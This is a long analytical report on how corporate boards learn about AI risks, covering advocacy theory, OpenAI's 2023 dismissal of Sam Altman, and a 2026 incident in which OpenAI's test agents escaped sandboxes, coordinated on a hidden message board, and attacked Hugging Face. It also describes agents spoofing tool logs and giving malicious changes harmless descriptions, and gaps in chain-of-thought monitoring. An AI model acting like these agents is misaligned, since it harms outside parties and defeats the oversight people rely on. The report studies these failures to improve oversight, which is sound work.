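A board that wants more than management's account could appoint one neutral investigator, or have one person argue for a release and another against it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues for the second arrangement, which courts use when they hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the argument, looking for evidence is hard work that an employer can't easily measure, so the employer pays according to the decision that follows.

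Suppose a company plans a limited release. Evidence of strong safeguards would lead the board to approve a wide release, and evidence of danger would lead it to cancel. If the board sees both kinds of evidence, it keeps to the plan. A search for either kind succeeds with probability x, and a single investigator gets a bonus w whenever the board changes the plan. Searching for one kind of evidence earns xw on average. Searching for both earns 2x(1 − x)w, because the board changes the plan only if exactly one search succeeds. When x is 50%, both amounts equal 0.5w, so the investigator gains nothing from the second search, however large the bonus.

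Using two advocates solves this problem. Each gets the bonus w only if the board changes the plan in the direction they argue for. An advocate who searches therefore earns x(1 − x)w on average, which is 0.25w when x is 0.5, and one who doesn't search earns nothing. A bonus of four times the cost of a search is then just enough to make both advocates search.

*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) points out that Dewatripont and Tirole assume the decision maker can commit to paying people according to the outcome. An AI company would have to promise its safety researchers a bonus for every cancelled launch, which would give them a reason to exaggerate. The argument is also weaker if the researchers care about safety and would search thoroughly without a bonus. Still, executives who gain from launches already have a reason to look for evidence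 in favour of launching, and perhaps nobody has a comparable reason to look for evidence against it.

Beniers and colleagues suggest that advocates take turns, as when a spending ministry proposes a budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. At an AI company, the executives could present their case for a release before the critics start searching. The company could then set the critics' reward based on what the executives found, which makes a thorough search cheaper. But this process takes longer, or produces less evidence if the launch date is fixed.

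Even if both sides work hard, they may not reveal much. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition between sources can increase or decrease what a decision maker learns, depending on which tests each source can run. Roughly, competition does not reduce what the decision maker learns when any source can add to what the others have revealed, in as much detail as it likes. The evaluator in the worked example could not do this, because it had a single fixed test that missed half of the unsafe models. An evaluator with enough access to retest exactly the models that management's test had passed could expose any loosening of that test. A critic who wanted to block releases might also slant the evidence by choosing tests that safe models often fail. Management could then respond with better tests that cleared the safe models. If both sides can keep responding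 to each other, the directors should end up close to the truth.

Other economists have found conditions under which rivals do worse. Kim finds that experts hired by the two sides in a lawsuit can leave the court more uncertain and its decision less accurate than a neutral expert appointed by the court would. Dur finds that competition makes political advisers less willing to produce information. Thordal-Le Quement considers a decision maker who consults experts one after another without knowing which are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage further consultation, so having more experts available can leave the decision maker worse off.

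*Competition in Persuasion* (2021), a laboratory experiment with the same title as Gentzkow and Kamenica's paper, gives some support to using two sources. Two senders revealed more in total than one did, and the person receiving the information earned more. But the two senders did not reveal everything, even where theory predicted they would. The experiment is weak evidence about people whose careers depend on a launch, but it suggests that a board shouldn't expect rivalry alone to bring out all the facts.

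A compromise between a rival and a neutral adviser is one who wants the same thing as the decision maker but holds a different opinion about the facts. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2008) find that advisers who disagree more work harder to find evidence but reveal less of what they find. Che and Kartik conclude that the best adviser disagrees at least somewhat. For a board inclined to approve a release, that could be a researcher who shares its goals but doubts that the model is ready.

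### When management does not know either

The theories of vague reporting and friendly boards assume that the manager knows the truth. Executives at an AI company often don't, because their own tests can miss a dangerous capability. Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory fits better, because the prosecutor and the judge start with the same beliefs. In the release example, management starts out knowing no more than the board, but it has the advantage of choosing what everyone will find out.

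Executives may also not admit when they are unsure. Backus and Little (2018) begin a paper on expert advice with a story about Daryl Morey, whose interviewers at the consulting firm McKinsey told him he didn't sound certain enough. When he said he wasn't certain, they explained that clients were paying too much for him to admit it. Backus and Little note that experts may have an incentive to overstate how precise their information is. Directors give executives the same incentive if they treat "we don't know" as a sign of incompetence.

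The release example also assumes that management cares only about getting approval. Real executives would suffer if an unsafe model caused a disaster, and a company could give them more reason to care about safety by tying their pay to it. Whether this would improve the board's information depends on how executives influence the board. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, an adviser who wants nearly the same thing as the decision maker gives more precise reports. But Kamenica and Gentzkow found that when the source chooses the test, aligning the two sides' interests more closely can reduce how much the decision maker learns.

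## What happened when OpenAI's directors lost confidence in what they were told?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. Those directors had come to believe that their main source of information was unreliable, so they had secretly developed another. The evidence they gathered convinced them, but they never showed it to the employees and executives whose support they needed.

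Much of what the public knows comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in April 2026. The witnesses spoke under oath, some in depositions, which are interviews lawyers record before a trial. But Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers had an interest in making Altman look dishonest.

### What the outside directors did not know

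OpenAI had six directors at the time of Altman's dismissal. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked there. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. She said the directors came to have "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

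Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that this did not surprise her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took it as a sign that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about not being told beforehand. Zilis was a less detached witness than Toner, because Musk's lawyers both called and represented her. Some of her answers also differed slightly from her deposition.

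Executives may have expected little public interest in ChatGPT and so seen no need to tell the board about the launch. OpenAI reportedly treated it as a "low-key research preview", and developers had been able to use its underlying model since March 2022. Still, the outside directors had no chance to ask whether the launch really was routine. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and presumably knew about it, so the insiders on the board probably had information that the other directors lacked.

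In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions".

### The disputed safety approvals

OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), that reviewed new models before release. It was not a board of directors, but OpenAI's directors relied on its approvals as a sign that somebody had checked a model.

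One dispute concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This is the clearest allegation that Altman told the board something false about safety, though he could have been mistaken rather than lying.

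Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India before the DSB had approved it, and Hagey reports that Altman did not tell the directors. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress who later wrote to Altman, say that Microsoft at first denied the test, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle and the press investigated. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, goes further than the summary of Hagey's reporting and says that Altman allowed the test. If so, he knew about it and could have told the directors. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, also testified about the India test, but she said that the model posed no huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The complaint that Microsoft skipped a check and the directors didn't hear about it would stand even if the check had found nothing.

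The dispute over a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, concerns what Altman allegedly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She said in her deposition that he told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) also reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Murati said she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. If she had accepted what Altman said, the DSB might never have reviewed the model, and the directors would have had no finding to ask about.

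Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. They put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and their paid expert on nonprofit governance. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming the lawyers' account was true. Sutskever, who had reported the episode to the directors, said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board.

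Even a genuine DSB approval would have given the directors only limited evidence that a model was safe. Toner described making AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### How the directors got a second source

Toner traced the dismissal to a conversation in which Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

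Sutskever, who was also on the board, said in a deposition on October 1, 2025, that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He talked to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots.

On the first page of the resulting 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board.

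Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She had her own doubts about Altman's leadership and had told directors about them. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman responded to her criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. If that is accurate, she had good reason to think that talking openly with the directors would have bad consequences for her.

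OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo with Sutskever and asked how he knew what he had written. He had relied on Murati for what he wrote about GPT-4 Turbo and had not spoken to Kwon. Murati had also passed on a claim from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, about why Altman had left an earlier job, and Sutskever included it without asking Lightcap. He also had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who had attended some of the meetings between Altman and Murati that the memo described. When Eddy asked why, he said that it had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed what Murati told him.

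Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other people. He did not know whether they had done so, and he could not recall discussing it with them.

When asked about the GPT-4 Turbo episode, Sutskever said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view of it, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful as "an invitation for further investigation". At the trial in May 2026, he confirmed that he had written the memo. Although he had spent months gathering evidence, as Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, he had done little to test it.

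### Why the evidence persuaded nobody else

On November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. They gave the public almost no detail. According to thezvi, they stayed quiet largely because they could not cite their evidence without revealing that much of it came from Murati. He adds that this does not explain why they didn't tell Murati herself.

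Executives soon gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the decision or resign, and threatened to quit if they did neither. Employees had little information about the reasons for the dismissal. Fortune (2023) reported that the company told them it resulted from a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board, and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave.

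Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati said that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process that people could trust. She had also been trying privately to reverse the decision. In texts that The Verge (2026) describes, she told Altman she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo it.

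Toner testified that Murati had been watching to see how events would turn out, without realising that the outcome depended on her, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a later interview with Murati.

Murati repeated her criticisms of Altman under oath. She said they were entirely about management and that problems with him continued after he returned. The directors had apparently also counted on her to support the dismissal, but an executive can believe that the chief executive misled her and still think that firing him would wreck the company.

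### The reply from OpenAI and Altman

After Altman's return, the new board set up a committee to investigate the dismissal. It included Bret Taylor, the board's chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. They hired the law firm WilmerHale, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's review.

WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal followed a "loss of trust". Fortune (2024) reported the firm's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners. OpenAI wrote in its summary that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The old directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer their concerns. The new board unanimously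 concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders.

WilmerHale's review deserves a lot of weight because, unlike Sutskever, the firm interviewed people involved and reviewed documents that outsiders have not seen. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself. Zilis testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened. The published summary does leave out the events behind the loss of trust, so a reader cannot tell which of the directors' allegations WilmerHale believed.

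OpenAI relied on the review when Toner repeated her criticisms in 2024. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the company said it was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues". Taylor and Summers, responding in The Economist to an article there by Toner and McCauley, said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Their account is good evidence of how he treated them, but weaker evidence of how he treated the board in 2022 and 2023. Neither man was on the board then, and a chief executive who has just lost and regained his job has a strong reason to keep the next board informed.

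WilmerHale's finding about product safety is compatible with Toner's account of the GPT-4 approvals, although it does not confirm it, because a director can think that the company's models are safe and still object to inaccurate reports about who approved them. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members* that Toner herself said the dismissal was not about AI safety. The finding is harder to reconcile with the letter from Warren and Trahan, who quote a press account in which the directors acted partly over "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences".

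Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo confronted him with the directors' accusations, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. It was reasonable to ask for specifics, but in these answers he did not explain what he had told the directors about GPT-4.

The advisory jury sided with Altman. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman kept the directors accurately informed.

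The table separates what the two sides seem to accept from what is still in dispute or missing from the public record.

| Event | Largely agreed | Disputed or unproven | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | The outside directors had no advance notice | Whether a "research preview" called for any | What Altman expected to happen when he decided not to tell them |
| GPT-4 enhancements | The DSB was supposed to review them | Whether Altman told the directors that it had approved all three | The DSB's decisions and the minutes of the board meeting |
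| GPT-4 test in India | Microsoft ran it before the DSB's approval | Whether Altman allowed it | When Altman learned of it |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Murati and Altman discussed whether it needed DSB review | Whether Altman misreported the legal advice | The DSB's records on the model |
| The dismissal | The directors had lost trust in Altman | Whether his conduct justified it | WilmerHale's full findings |

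### Can a board check the chief executive it depends on?

Toner's experience suggests that a board cannot act as a check on a chief executive it relies on for information. For example, she could not ask about ChatGPT before its launch because she did not know about it.

The GPT-4 enhancements fit it less well. If Hagey's reporting is right, Toner discovered that Altman's account was wrong well before Sutskever wrote his memo. She could do this because the DSB had made its own decisions, against which Altman's account could be checked. So a board can check a chief executive on a particular point if someone else holds a record and a director thinks to ask for it. But Toner learned the truth later, and a correction that comes after the directors have acted on the original report may be too late to affect a release.

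Some claims are easy for directors to check. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. According to thezvi, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, though McCauley had not said so. Sutskever disliked the article and at one point supported removing Toner, so a false report of McCauley's opinion could have helped change who sat on the board. Any director could have found out the truth by calling McCauley. This allegation comes from Hagey's reporting, relayed by a blogger who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, but asking colleagues directly about views attributed to them is worthwhile even if the allegation is false.

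Boumosleh and Reeb recommend having insiders on the board besides the chief executive. OpenAI had two, Sutskever and Brockman, but for a long time this did not help. Sutskever waited because he expected most of the directors to side with Altman. An insider who disagrees with the chief executive needs some confidence that the other directors will listen, and a way to talk to them when the chief executive isn't there. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) later gained the power to halt a release, which may give insiders more reason to speak up but does not by itself give them a private way to do so.

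### Does a secret source solve the problem?

Sutskever's memo let the outside directors hear from someone other than Altman, but it left them dependent on Murati. A simple calculation shows why the number of examples in a memo can be a poor guide to its strength. Suppose directors start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a chief executive regularly misleads people. Each witness would say so 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it isn't. After one witness says so, the directors' confidence should be 80%. After three witnesses who formed their opinions separately, it should be

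0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98%.

If the second and third witnesses only repeat what the first one told them, it should stay at 80%. More stories from the same person don't help much if the doubt is about whether that person sees things accurately.

The OpenAI directors were somewhere between these cases. Screenshots are better evidence than recollections because they show what people wrote at the time, although whoever picks them can leave out messages that would change their meaning. The directors also had their own experience of Altman and what Toner had found out about the DSB. Murati later repeated the GPT-4 Turbo allegation under oath. The memo may well have been right about the main points, but the directors had no good way of knowing how much of it was right when they voted.

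Secrecy made this harder to fix. If the directors had asked Kwon what advice he gave, or Yoon what happened in the meetings, Altman might have learned of the investigation and tried to stop it. That risk is a reason to choose the order of interviews carefully, and perhaps to hold several on the same day, but it isn't much of a reason to skip them. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and he did not claim to have skipped the interviews because of that risk.

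Murati also had a stake in the outcome, because the directors made her interim chief executive. Nothing in her conduct suggests that she wanted Altman's job, since she quickly began working to bring him back. Her interests differed from Altman's, which made her a useful second source, but the directors also needed her to take over the company and help convince its staff. When she opposed the dismissal, they had not prepared anyone else to do either, and they were still unwilling to reveal the evidence she had supplied.

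## What goes wrong when one internal team holds the evidence?

A company can have evidence of a serious risk in its own records and still fail to act if the few people who see it don't understand it or don't pass it on. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents were communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. About six weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Between those two events, the leaders who handled a related security incident did not know about the agents' message board. It is not publicly known whether any director knew.

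### The warnings, in order

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers that limit what a model can reach. Many sandboxes shared a server running a program called Artifactory, from which agents could download software packages. The agents used this server to post messages to one another and to reach the internet.

According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed on May 12, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team in the report or describe what the team did with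 the observation.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, gave themselves administrator access to the server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a systematic search of the network for open connections. Responders traced the search to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required".

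The agents kept their access for another week and overloaded the server late on July 4. On July 5, responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline. They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and the rebuild also wiped the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6 and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

Agents regained internet access just after midnight on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and had a new message board later that day. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 joined the attack.

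Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and said it had told law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent but did not know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19, a new alert about the package server led OpenAI to investigate again. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

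Wijk and colleagues, who work for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, give the same dates as OpenAI for the new message board and the attack. But within the limits OpenAI set, they looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, and it was not their job to confirm OpenAI's account, so the dates of the missed warnings in May and June come only from OpenAI. That account is embarrassing enough to be believable, but it may leave out more embarrassing warnings.

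### What the directors were told

OpenAI has not said publicly what its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was told about these events, or when. The committee was involved by July 24, when OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that its review was proceeding "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". That was three days after the public disclosure, but the directors may have known much earlier.

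The technical report doesn't settle the question. OpenAI wrote that, once it understood the scope of the activity, the teams responding reported regularly to executive leadership. It described the SSC's role only in general terms, as "independent Board-level oversight" of safety and security practices. The agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI to report annually on progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to explain in the first of these reports how it kept the committee informed.

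If the executives had been completely open with the SSC on July 6, they could have told the directors that agents had broken into a server and that evaluations would resume the next day. They probably could not have told them about the message board, because OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it.

A director who heard about the break-in could still have asked what the agents had been doing on the server and whether anyone had seen them do it before. Those questions might have led someone to the June 27 responders or the team that noticed the board in May. But evaluations resumed two days after responders found the break-in, so the directors would have had to hear about it almost immediately.

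### How long each discovery took

The table compares incidents at OpenAI with one disclosure by Anthropic. On July 30, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations. The earliest incident was in April. Not For Private Gain reports that Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems after a test accidentally ran without a sandbox.

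| Incident | Began | Company noticed | Company told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board at OpenAI | May 12 | Late May, without seeing its significance | Early August |
| Agents' administrator access to OpenAI's package server | June 26 | Alert on June 27; break-in found on July 5 | By August 26 |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic models' access to three organisations | April, for the earliest | By July 30 | July 30 |

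The attack became public five days after it began, when Hugging Face disclosed it, and OpenAI admitted its part five days after that. The message board took about 12 weeks to become public. One reason is that Hugging Face noticed the attack and published its own account, which gave OpenAI's investigators something to compare their evidence with. Nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed the message board, and only the company's own staff can report problems like that.

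These delays are only roughly comparable. A message board in a training run is a less obvious emergency than a break-in at another company, and a company may have good reasons to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. A director would also want to know when the board heard about each incident, but those dates are not public for the OpenAI incidents.

### Why the people who saw the evidence did not understand it

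By June 27, according to OpenAI, responders had connected the suspicious activity to a message board. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know the message board existed. So the information had not reached them even within the part of the company responsible for responding, well before the stage at which executives would report to directors.

OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff thought the run could continue. One possible reason is that ExploitGym is supposed to make models hack. A security engineer who traces suspicious activity to a hacking test may reasonably think the test explains it. A researcher who studies whether models stay within their instructions would have been more likely to ask why agents in separate sandboxes were working together.

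The same difference could explain the July repair. Responders treated the break-in as a server fault and fixed the vulnerabilities the agents had used. But some of the agents came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the original message board was running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that severe forms of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during one of that model's training runs. Rebuilding the server did not change what the model had learned, and its agents soon set up another board by writing messages in folder names.

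If someone had understood the warning in May, OpenAI would have had a chance to stop the attack and could also have stopped the training run before it reinforced the behavior.

The test results held another part of the explanation. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Someone who compared the test results with the June 27 alert might have guessed that agents with impossible tasks were looking for another way to succeed, but a security responder would not normally have a reason to study the scores.

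The important warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight, but OpenAI has not published how many alerts its responders receive or how often they turn out to be harmless. Its two accounts of August 26 differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter article says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, saying that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

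Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That makes the attack look more foreseeable. It may also explain why the warnings seemed unremarkable, since staff who have seen several similar incidents end without harm tend to expect the same of the next one.

The case has a practical lesson about where to add a second source. Suppose the first team to see some evidence has a 20% chance of recognising its importance, because it lacks the context. The warning then has to pass through three managers, who each pass it on 90% of the time. The chance that it reaches the directors is

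0.2 × 0.9³ ≈ 15%.

Now give the first team a second route to the directors, with three other managers. The chance rises only to about 19%, and no number of extra routes can raise it above 20%, because the team usually has nothing it thinks is worth reporting. If a separate team sees the same raw evidence and has its own route, with the same odds at each step, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.146)² ≈ 27%.

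Twenty-seven percent is still poor, and the two teams will do worse than this if they have the same training and miss the same things. Adding someone with different expertise who recognises the problem half the time would help more than adding another team like the first.

### Monitoring that did not run

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which scan the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of misbehavior, could have supplied some of the missing context. Before the incident, OpenAI applied them to many of its large training runs and to most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not to the evaluations that led to the attack.

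OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company is assessing its own system, which it has expanded since the incident. OpenAI also says that when it reviewed past runs, it used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behavior. Monitors without that hindsight might have been slower. An alert would also have helped only if its readers had decided to stop the evaluation, and the people who read the June 27 alert did not stop it.

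Because of this gap, an accurate report about monitoring could have misled the board. Before July, executives could truthfully have told the SSC that OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents, and a director might have assumed that this included the riskiest ones. But the agents in ExploitGym were monitored less than ordinary coding agents, even though they needed more monitoring. They had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products because the test was meant to measure everything a model could do.

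Directors can guard against this by asking for a list of the places where the company runs its most capable models and the monitoring used in each. An empty entry is much easier to notice than a sentence missing from a report. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The SSC could check the list against that rule.

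### When assessors work for the people who want to continue

The staff who judge a warning may also weigh the consequences differently from the directors. Let p be the chance that an evaluation will lead to a serious breach if it continues. Suppose that pausing costs C and a breach costs H. It makes sense to pause when

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

If the directors think a breach would be 200 times as bad as pausing the test, they will want to pause whenever the risk of a breach is above 0.5%. The staff on call may feel the full effect of a pause, because their manager wants the results this week, but most of the harm from a breach would fall on other people. If a breach feels only 10 times as bad to them as a pause, they will continue until the risk reaches 10%. At a risk of 3%, the staff would let the test run and the directors would stop it, even if both groups understood the evidence perfectly.

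There is no public evidence that this happened on June 27. The internal model behind most of the attack was not meant for release, so nobody was waiting to sell it. But OpenAI uses these evaluations to decide what safeguards its products need, and a long pause in them could delay a launch.

OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts addresses part of this problem. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule would have made pausing the default on June 27, when staff instead needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI also plans to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but the outline of this plan doesn't include a step for telling the SSC.

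Who manages the assessors is also central to a dispute about OpenAI's Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, and the company replied that it still has the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that work on biological and cyber risks moved into the teams that build the systems.

Both accounts could be true, because a team can keep its name after most of its work has gone elsewhere. Whether a Preparedness team still appears on the organisation chart matters less to a director than who now runs the evaluations, who decides the evaluators' pay and promotion, and who can stop them from sending a result to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

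The Next Web also gives the argument for splitting up such a team. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and its members may be too far from the models to understand them well. The Hugging Face incident lends the argument some support, because people who knew how the research model had behaved in training might have interpreted the alerts better. The argument is weaker for a model's final assessment. Engineers who built the model will know more about its weaknesses, but they also have the most to lose if it is late. A company could let the engineers run the tests and have someone outside their team judge the results.

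The alerts in June and July came from security tools and went to security responders, and nothing public shows that the Preparedness team was supposed to handle them. It would therefore be a mistake to blame the reorganisation for the missed warnings.

Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. The timing does not show that his departure contributed to the attack or that he left because of the warnings. But the head of a team often knows which concerns its members have raised and which ones management set aside, and may not have written all of this down. OpenAI promised the SSC regular contact with representatives of its safety and security teams, so the directors can also lose someone they had learned to trust when a representative leaves or a team is reorganised. The SSC could interview heads of safety teams before they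 leave, without other executives present.

### When the company's own models do the assessing

Frontier AI companies increasingly use their own models to check the behavior of other models, because there is too much material for people to review alone. After the attack, OpenAI's reviews covered millions of records of its models at work. Even the narrower investigation by Wijk and colleagues involved more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The investigators had to give much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

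Those agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. In one episode, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the original account might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found no evidence that either analyst had understated the deception on purpose, but a director who read only the summaries would have misunderstood what happened.

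The transcripts were not completely reliable either. Some agents had developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found this spoofing in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the examples they saw were small. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different runs or different logs, and a director who had read both would know to ask whether they do.

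Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. This figure could affect a board's view of how quickly AI development is speeding up and how much human oversight remains. Directors will overestimate how far automation has gone if the ratings are too high, and may be slow to notice that people are losing control of the work if they are too low. Outsiders cannot tell from the percentage alone which error is more likely. If Anthropic used a different model for the later ratings, part of the increase could come from the change of model.

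Disclosing that a model made the ratings is helpful, but directors also need to know how often people checked them and how often they disagreed. A fairly small check can reveal a lot. Suppose that an AI reviewer has cleared thousands of transcripts and missed a serious problem in 1% of them. If a person reads 300 of the cleared transcripts, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the misses is

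1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Reading a sample of transcripts helps only if the reader can recognise a problem. Even an expert could miss one, because the transcripts are long and some have been doctored. Someone outside the team that ran the evaluation should choose the sample, because a team that picks its own transcripts can leave out embarrassing ones.

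## How do the agenda, the summary and the timing change what a board decides?

The people who condense a company's test results, transcripts and incident logs for the directors can change what the board decides without concealing anything. For example, they can put a bad result on page 90 or schedule it for the meeting after the launch. Frontier AI companies keep their board papers confidential, so the best evidence of how this happens comes from three investigations in other fields, where investigators could read the papers and question the people who prepared them.

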